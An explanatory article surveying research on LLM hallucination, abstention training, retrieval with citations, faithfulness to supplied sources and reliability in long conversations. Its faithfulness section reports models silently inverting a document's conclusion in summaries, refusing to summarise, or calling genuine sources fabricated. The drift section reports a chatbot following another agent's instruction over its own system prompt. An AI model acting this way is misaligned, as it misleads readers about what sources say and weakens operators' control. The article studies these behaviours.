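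Hintsanen also tried a check outside the model. It scored each answer on how closely repeated runs agreed, how well the answer held up when the question was reworded, and how many of its words came from the supplied text. If the average of the three scores was too low, it blocked the answer. The check blocked answers to at least 98 of the 100 TruthfulQA questions, even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and never blocked an answerable item. But while the plain instruction caught every item with conflicting sources, the check let through 70% of GPT-4o's answers to them, because the model consistently answered from one source.

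### Announcing what an error costs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, put a scoring rule much like Kalai's into the prompt and tested it on questions that all have an answer. They asked the model to state its confidence and told it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also listed five principles, the first of which was to always tell the truth. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer.

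The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards little-known subjects. The plain instruction was for the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
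| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | No instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Every instruction made the answers that models still gave more accurate, but the plain instruction had unpredictable effects. It made Llama withhold almost all of its answers, and it made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld only 19% of them. When Zong and colleagues also counted the forced guesses, the overall error rate changed only modestly, so nearly all of the gain came from selecting which answers to give rather than from getting more questions right.

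Under the announced points, answering is worthwhile only if the probability p of being correct satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means that p must exceed 0.7. A model that applied this rule with accurate confidence would be wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers. With I-CALM, all three models were wrong in more than 30% of their answers, so each would have earned more points by replying "I don't know" to every question.

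More extreme payoffs show that the numbers in the prompt influenced how often GPT-5 mini abstained but did not work as a rule for when to answer. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure, but its error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know" and still only 1 for a right answer, no question was worth answering. The model became much more cautious but still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had available.

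Adding the principles to the payoffs and the request for confidence reduced the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 42% to 36%, but it also reduced the share of questions the model answered from 68% to 56%. Per 100 questions, that is about eight fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones. Gopher's prompt also described an assistant that always tells the truth, but it never showed that assistant admitting ignorance. I-CALM's prompt presents "I don't know" as a respectable reply, so its call for truthfulness encourages the model to use it.

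A developer can also collect a model's answers and withhold those with the lowest stated confidence, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to answer. When Zong and colleagues did this and kept as many answers as I-CALM had given, GPT-5 mini's error rate was 32.3%, slightly lower than with I-CALM. The error rate was about the same for Gemini and clearly higher for Llama.

### Error rates of recent models

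GPT-5 mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite are the small versions of their families, and PopQA favours obscure facts, so the error rates of 53% and 44% are probably much higher than a user of the largest models would see on everyday questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons before answering.

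Any such rate also depends on how the test scores abstention. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models with questions that each ask for three facts about one subject. Each correct fact earns one point, and abstaining from the whole question also earns one point, so a model gains by answering only if it expects to get more than one fact right. The same honest replies would score lower on a test that gives no points for abstaining.

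### Invented details in medical cases

Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user. In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues tested how models respond to such falsehoods, using 300 short patient descriptions that each contained one made-up detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it.

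Six models produced false continuations in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the style of prompt. A one-line caution reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the false continuation is the most probable one.

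The caution probably worked because it asks for something the models can often do. Recognizing that "serum neurostatin" is an unfamiliar term doesn't require a fact the model lacks, whereas naming a tennis champion it doesn't know does. A doctor would still find 23% alarming. Because every description contained an invented detail, these rates also don't show how often the caution would make a model doubt a genuine but rare test.

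### A choice between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why models need to be told to say so if they can often detect that something is wrong. They used both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, where either nobody knows the answer or the supplied text leaves it out.

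Before writing its first token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence". A positive difference favours an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

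The difference helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. For a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. On those, the models leaned towards answering less than usual, but still enough to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the parts of each network that cause this difference, by learning which parts they could switch off without harming the separation between the two kinds of question. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention tend to be in later ones and are often too weak to reverse the earlier parts' effect. Amplifying the late parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about ten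 percentage points, but raised needless abstentions by nearly as much. An instruction that makes abstention more likely for all questions would probably have the same drawback.

The researchers made better use of the same signals by training a small classifier on the activity of these parts and letting it decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own leaning, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The classifier had labelled examples to learn from, which the model did not, but an equally large classifier trained on other parts of the network did no better than the model's own leaning. So in these models, the second condition of the scoring rule fails at least some of the time, because information about whether to answer is present but does not determine the output. The finding covers only unanswerable questions, and a model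 that has stored a wrong date with high confidence may contain no such signal.

### Training a model to abstain

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with instructions to choose "I Don't Know" unless they were certain. In training, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B, and its last row is for an abstention reward of 0.3.

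| Qwen-3-4B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Option and instruction | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The instruction alone had a small effect, while training had a large one. After training, 82% of the answers the model still gave were right, up from 71%. But the share of questions it answered correctly fell by 17 percentage points, as much as the share it answered wrongly. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures could easily be off by several points.

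The results for the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, depended heavily on the reward for abstaining. It abstained on 7% of the questions when the reward was −0.25, on 78% when it was 0, and on all of them when it was 0.3. On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training did not teach it to abstain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs, and before training Granite replied "I don't know" to just 0.03% of the problems, despite the instruction. Jha and colleagues first had to fine-tune it on examples in which they had replaced 30% of the answers with "I don't know".

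Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that most comparisons can't show whether training is the better way to get a model to withhold the answers it should. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of answers fixed.

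They compared TruthRL, a method that rewards abstention much as Jha and colleagues did, with the untrained starting model under an external confidence threshold. TruthRL made fewer errors. But when the threshold used their best confidence measure, which samples several answers and checks how far they agree in meaning, both methods were equally good at choosing what to withhold, and about 84% of the answers each withheld would have been wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Jha and colleagues' mathematics results fit this, since training raised Granite's right answers from 46% to 66% without any abstention.

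Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to be accurate and used a threshold outside the model to decide when it should abstain. With a confidence measure based on the model's internal activity, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's for the same number of answers, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin is small, but developers can set the threshold differently for a hospital and a quiz app that use the same model, whereas TruthRL's rate of answering hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards.

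Setting the threshold in the prompt would be more convenient, and training might eventually make that possible. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models on confidence targets stated in the prompt did not make them behave differently for different targets. It proposes a new reinforcement learning method that trains the model to decide whether to answer or abstain according to whatever target the user writes.

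## Supplying the facts in the prompt

If a model lacks a fact, a developer can put it in the prompt, so it matters much less whether the model learned it in training. This is probably the best objection to Rae and colleagues' conclusion about prompting, and much of it is right. One sentence about Emma Raducanu's victory would very likely have corrected Gopher's answer about the 2021 US Open, just as a scripted exchange let the model describe Joe Biden's swearing-in as a past event.

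Developers cannot write down in advance every fact that users will ask about. With retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents for relevant text after the user asks a question, then inserts what it finds into the prompt. The model answers from that text.

Putting a match report that names the winner in the prompt can lead a model to answer "Raducanu" rather than "Osaka", which an instruction to be truthful can't do because it is identical for every question.

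### From a question to a quotation

DeepMind's GopherCite, the version of Gopher that backs its answers with quotations, is an early example. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how it answers a question:

1. The program sends the user's question, unchanged, to Google Search and collects the top documents.
2. It shows the model the question together with as much of one document as will fit.
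3. The model writes an answer, followed by a quotation from that document. The program repeats this with each document in turn, often until it has 16 or 64 answers.
4. A reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer with its quotation. The program picks the one with the highest score.
5. If even that score is below a threshold, the program replies "I don't know" instead.

The model writes the answer before the quotation, so the probability of the two together is

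P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The second factor means the model picks a quotation to fit an answer it has already written. Menick and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

The program guarantees that each quotation is real by allowing only tokens that continue an exact passage from the document while the model is quoting. A prompt can make misquotation less likely but can't rule it out. Without the constraint, the largest fine-tuned model quoted word for word only about 75% of the time.

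DeepMind's post introducing the system, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives an example of the benefit. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, plain Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980.

### Search combined with training

Google's LaMDA also used search, but only after writing a draft. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is very unlikely, because Gascoigne held no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, more than fifty years after Miró began his career. LaMDA then ran two searches, which returned nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement.

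Thoppilan and colleagues measured the results by groundedness:

groundedness = replies whose claims known sources support / replies that make claims about the outside world

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it isn't counted. The 73.2% reported earlier for LaMDA is its groundedness. LaMDA also cited a web address in 65% of the replies that needed one. When it played Mount Everest in an educational role, about 30% of its replies still contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

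LaMDA had to learn how to use search. Crowdworkers looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found, and Google fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 turns of this dialogue. In one example, the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search tool returns 35, and the model learns to write 35. LaMDA's scores therefore reflect both the search results and the fine-tuning.

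The same is true of GopherCite, but Menick and colleagues also tested Gopher with only a prompt and search results, on 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the accompanying quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

| Version, all with search results | Plausible and supported |
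|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, quotation chosen by the model | 20.7% |
| Prompted Gopher, quotation matched by a program | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 46.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 16 answers | 66.9% |

The margins of error are six to eight points, so the fully trained model's first answer was not clearly better than the answer from the best prompted version, which selected from eight drafts. The large gain came when the reward model chose among 16 answers. In this test, training seems to have helped more with judging answers than with writing them.

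The best version of GopherCite scored 80% on 115 short factual questions, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected. Its score rose above 90% when it was allowed to decline 30% of the questions. Menick and colleagues trained the model always to answer, so it declines only because of the threshold.

### Supported but false answers

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Gopher with a question-answering prompt and no search gave true and informative answers 21.2% of the time, so search and training together made almost no difference. The share of true answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% with Gopher to 22.4% with GopherCite, probably in part because Gopher more often avoided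 error by giving empty replies.

Some of these answers came from passages that were never meant literally. GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Menick and colleagues point out that few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the model would have had nothing to quote in support of a true answer. It did much better when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because there are articles that debunk the ten-per-cent myth. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite such mistakes, so search may still be useful for ordinary questions, but an answer can match its source perfectly and still be false. The danger is greater if the search covers social media, as with xAI's chatbot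 Grok, which reads posts on X.

A relevant passage can also fail to support the answer. When a user asked what date the pubs ran dry in a Welsh rugby poem, GopherCite added a date, 17 March 1977, that was not in the lines it quoted, although the quotation was exact and about the right event.

### When a source contradicts the weights

A model sometimes follows what it learned in training instead of the passage it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models change a source's content when it conflicts with their training.

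The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair describe a large study in the same words and differ only in its conclusion. The "confirming" version has a conclusion that the models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, while the "opposing" version has one they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The models had to summarise each document in one sentence. A faithful summary repeats the document's conclusion even if it is false.

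Another language model sorted the summaries into eight categories. In a sample of 100 summaries, its classification of each as faithful or unfaithful matched the majority view of five human raters every time. The summaries in this table are invented to illustrate the categories.

| Behaviour | Summary of the document about the Sun |
|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. |
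| Transparent disclaimer | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. |
| Editorial labelling | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. |
| Interpretive reframing | This is a fictional report about the Sun orbiting the Earth. |
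| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. |

Zahraei and colleagues count the first two as faithful. Most of the others at least alert the reader that something is wrong, but silent inversion gives no warning, so a reader who trusts the summary believes the opposite of what the document contains.

The next table gives the percentage of faithful summaries. For the last column, the researchers added a mitigating prompt that told the models to report only what the document states, without adding their own knowledge, opinions or judgments.

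| Model | Confirming source | Opposing source | Opposing source, mitigating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 86.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 96.4 | 73.2 | 68.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 96.6 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 96.9 | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 96.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 75.5 |

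All the models could do the task, as the first column shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest (February 2026), had the largest gap between the two kinds of source. But it seldom misled the reader, because it mostly refused or added a correction and inverted only about 2% of the opposing claims. GPT-4o had a smaller gap but silently inverted 8%. A single faithfulness score therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order for anyone who mainly wants to avoid being deceived.

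The mitigating prompt helped most models, and it helped GPT-4o a great deal. In a version of the test without a system prompt, it cut GPT-4o's silent inversions from 8.7% to 0.6%. In one of the remaining cases, a document claimed that nuclear radiation "always causes immediate death at any dose", and GPT-4o summarised it as evidence against that claim, although the prompt had told it to report only what the document said.

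Zahraei and colleagues compared fifteen models with and without this prompt. Four became less faithful with it and one did not change, though the body of the paper counts all five as worse. Without the prompt, Gemma 3 12B often repeated a prejudiced claim and then added a disclaimer. The prompt banned such additions, and the model's faithfulness on documents about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

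Post-training caused much of the problem. Tulu 3 70B's gap was only 4 points after fine-tuning, but rose to 31 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the same step, silent inversions on documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims rose from 6% to 47%. Safety training accounts for part of this. When the researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter model without the safety examples, the gap on such documents was 33 points instead of 40.

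Training can also reduce the gap. Zahraei and colleagues retrained another Tulu model on pairs in which the preferred answer was the faithful summary, and its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether retraining made the model less safe or less capable.

### Would a model override a correct source?

When a source contradicted the model in these experiments, the model was often closer to the truth if it departed from the source. Retrieval has the reverse problem when the source is right and the model's weights are out of date, but the documents did not test that case directly.

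The gap was close to zero on contested topics, such as immigration policy or the nature of consciousness. This suggests that a model overrides a source only if training has left it with a confident answer. If so, a model would usually accept a report of a tennis final played after training ended. It might not accept an announcement that a long-serving president has left office, because thousands of pages in the training text may name that person as president.

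A model can also treat correct claims as suspect. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step before summarising, it was faithful to only 42.4% of the confirming sources, down from 99.0%. It often described them as fabricated or hypothetical. The researchers had in fact made the documents up, but a user who asks for a summary of a genuine report would not want it described that way.

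In another version of the test, which is closer to retrieval, the models had to answer a question about the study's conclusion using only the document. The gap was 4 points for DeepSeek-V3, 24 for GPT-4o and 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Silent inversions, the most alarming behaviour, were much rarer with ordinary writing. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked only for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, but they mostly hedged. Only 2 of the 4,592 summaries in this part of the study were silent inversions.

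### Context that does not contain the answer

A passage that names the tennis champion answers the question, but much of the context that people put into prompts only narrows the possibilities. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) measured how much such context helps with medical images. They showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images with known diagnoses. Each model saw every image once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, for a total of 1,260 assessments in each condition.

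| | Image alone | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Assessments with a hallucination | 83.5% | 67.4% |

Here a hallucination is a reported finding that is absent from the image, or a mistake about the image type or body part. (The count for the first condition, 1,026 of 1,260, is 81.4%, not 83.5%.) Context more than doubled the number of correct diagnoses, but two thirds of the assessments still contained a hallucination.

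The comparison slightly overstates what the patient's details contributed, because the longer prompt also named the type of image and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis. Mistakes about the type of image or body part were rare in any case, and nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings.

One would expect this if the models were reasoning mainly from the text. A patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely, but they don't reveal what is in the image. The models often cited the symptoms to explain their diagnoses without pointing to any specific feature in the image. Context also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

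The researchers used models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between December 2024 and March 2025, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between the two prompts is more likely to still apply, because a patient's complaint would lack the information in an image however well a model could read images.

### The errors that remain

Suppose that a search finds a passage with the right answer 90% of the time, that the model reads such a passage correctly 95% of the time, and that it then reports what it has read 97% of the time instead of reverting to its training. These numbers are made up. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance of a right answer is

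0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

For a fact missing from the weights, that is far better than the 5% that the hypothetical model from earlier got by guessing. But if errors are independent, the chance of ten right answers in a row is still only about 15%. Even if the model read and reported the search results perfectly, the chance of a single right answer would rise only to 90%, because the search fails one time in ten.

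A user who opens the cited page can discover that the model misread it or stated the opposite, but if the page itself is wrong, it will seem to confirm the model's answer. A developer can't solve both problems with one instruction, because telling a model to stick to its source stops it from replacing correct facts with outdated ones from its training, but also stops it from correcting a page that is wrong. The mitigating prompt made DeepSeek-V3 report 97% of the opposing claims faithfully, and nearly all of those that had a definite answer were false.

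## Reworded requests and long conversations

Most scores in the earlier sections come from asking each question in one wording, often as the first message of a conversation. Users phrase the same request in many ways, add details later and argue with the answers.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of a request matters. They started with IFEval, a standard test of 541 requests whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A language model wrote nine variants of each request. Three rephrase it, and three add an instruction that doesn't conflict with the original, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The other three change a detail, so that a blog post of "at least 400 words" becomes one of "around 450 words", or apply the same requirement to a different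 task. Another model checked the variants for mistakes. In a test on 3,000 deliberately flawed requests, this checker missed three.

The reliable@10 measure counts a request as a success only if the model handles all ten versions of it correctly.

Even a good model should score much lower on this measure than on the ordinary one. If it succeeds on each version 95% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance is higher if the failures cluster. Suppose the model succeeds 99% of the time on each version of the easier 80% of requests, and 79% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 95%, but its chance of handling all ten versions of a request is

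0.8 × 0.99^10 + 0.2 × 0.79^10 ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

If it always failed the same 5% of requests and never any others, the figure would be 95%.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The table shows four of them, and its last column raises the ordinary score to the tenth power.

| Model | Ordinary score | reliable@10 | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
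| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 did best, but its score still fell by a relative 18.3%, while Qwen3-0.6B's fell by 61.8%. Model rankings also differ between the ordinary score and reliable@10. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B came 17th on the ordinary score and 7th on reliable@10.

All four models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, so the failures must cluster. A user whose request falls in one of these clusters may try several wordings and fail each time, while most other users never notice a problem.

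Small changes to a request could make the models fail. Random sampling doesn't explain the failures, because by default the models took the most probable token at every step. In a trial with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many requests it had handled before. Rephrasing a request caused fewer failures than adding an instruction. GPT-5 handled the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of requests, but the original and all three versions with an added instruction for only 86.5%.

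Some system prompts that gave the model a persona cut reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and the same prompt affected different models differently. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy in the tests described earlier, so a developer who adds one for tone should test it again whenever the underlying model changes.

The most effective remedy Dong and colleagues tried was to generate several answers and reject the bad ones. It let the small model Qwen3-4B overtake Llama 3.3 70B. The method suits IFEval well because IFEval's instructions concern format, which is much easier to check than truth.

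Failures also add up over a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check models' replies in real conversations for undesirable behaviour. Grok 4.7 did best of the 16 models tested, failing 20.1% of the individual checks, and GPT-6 Astra came second, failing 24.0%. Yet Grok failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening replies. The figure for whole conversations is higher partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail.

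### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models could still do a task when the user revealed it gradually. They split 600 requests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

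The experiment tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. The researchers ran each request ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces over several messages, and performance fell by 39% on average. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

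They separated ability from reliability by comparing repeated runs of each request. A model's "aptitude" is its score at the 90th percentile, roughly what it achieves in its best runs. Its "unreliability" is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split request were about 50 points apart on average. Most of the models could still do most of the tasks, but their success varied greatly from run to run.

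Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose a full solution too early, guess the missing details, and then rely on their own wrong attempts. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Additional experiments with two models tested whether repeating the user's messages would help.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
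|---|---|---|
| Original request, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with earlier pieces repeated in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows, where the model has just received a message with all the pieces. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when that message stood alone and 76.6 when it followed the conversation. The earlier turns contained no extra facts about the task, so the presence of those turns, including the model's own attempts, must have caused the 14-point drop.

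Removing randomness from the model's replies didn't solve the problem either. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole request was in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it was split across several. GPT-4o mini's unreliability on split requests did not improve at all.

Researchers disagree about what to call this. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. They report that a method for correcting this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance. The small fall in aptitude supports their claim about capability, but an assistant that gives a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next is still unreliable, whatever the cause. Laban and Hayashi also didn't tell the models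 how to handle incomplete requests, so a system prompt telling the models to ask clarifying questions before answering might have reduced the loss.

The users were simulated, but even two-message conversations caused the problem. It also persists in newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a similar test of five models, in which every model's score dropped, by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen) on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieval doesn't remove the loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the top-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 points when it had to search for information over several turns.

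*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25 points over two further turns. But follow-up questions may be harder, which could account for part of the fall.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested whether personal assistants keep using the right evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 did so throughout in 76 of 100 cases and was nearly stable overall. Claude 4.5 Haiku got clearly worse, and the open models got worse still. Some frontier models can therefore remain stable on some tasks, but a good score on single questions does not show which ones.

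### Each turn as further evidence

The formula from the first section suggests why earlier turns matter so much. To the model, the system prompt, the user's messages and its own replies are all text to condition on. Each of them changes the odds that the model is continuing careful rather than careless text:

odds now = odds at the start × effect of the prompt × effect of turn 1 × effect of turn 2 × …

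In the invented example, the expert prompt raised the odds of careful text from 3:7 to 4:1, a factor of about 9.3. Ten user messages could almost exactly cancel that increase without contradicting the prompt if each were 1.25 times as likely in careless text as in careful text, since 1.25^10 is also about 9.3.

The model's own replies are also evidence of whether the text is careful or careless. If careless text is wrong 50% of the time and careful text 10%, a wrong reply is five times as likely in careless text. One wrong reply therefore cuts the odds of careful text from 4:1 to 0.8:1 and the chance that the next answer is right from 82% to 68%. A right reply raises that chance to 85%. Chance differences in early replies can thus make one conversation go well and another badly, much as Laban and Hayashi observed.

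But this doesn't explain the fall in average performance. Averaged over right and wrong first answers, the second answer still has about an 82% chance of being right (0.82 × 85% + 0.18 × 68%). The average falls in the snowball test because the model guesses before it has the information, then relies too heavily on that guess once it does.

### Instructions that lose their hold

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence can outweigh a prompt, but the prompt's contribution never shrinks. Real models may also give the prompt less weight as the conversation grows. In the coin-flip tests described earlier, older flips counted for less than recent ones.

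In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long a chatbot keeps following its system prompt. They gave two copies of a chatbot their own instructions and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One might have to reply in French, for instance, and the other to sound joyful. To test the first chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced the other's message with a set question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

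Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other chatbot's, even though that instruction reached it only through the other chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens. Before producing a token, each part of the network that performs attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The system prompt's share is

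π = sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens.

In a smaller Llama 2 model, the researchers found that the prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly, the share would instead fall with every added token, and a 100-token prompt would have 20% once the text reached 500 tokens and 5% at 2,000. They explain the pattern with a theory of a simplified network, in which the model's own words stay close to the prompt in the internal representation, while a user's words introduce new directions.

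They acknowledge that they observed the two declines together but did not show that one causes the other. As a further test, they replaced the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made the model follow its instruction for longer. So did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, which worked better late in a conversation but took up much of the available space. Both remedies lowered scores on a general knowledge test. The first remedy's success supports the attention hypothesis, though forcing more attention onto a prompt might reduce drift whatever its cause.

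Models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also drift. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested several modern models on 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, and all followed their users' constraints less well as the conversations grew longer. Resetting the constraints partway through restored the original performance, which then declined faster than before. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues that found a similar decline across several model designs. The figure of eight rounds applies only to the models Li and colleagues tested.

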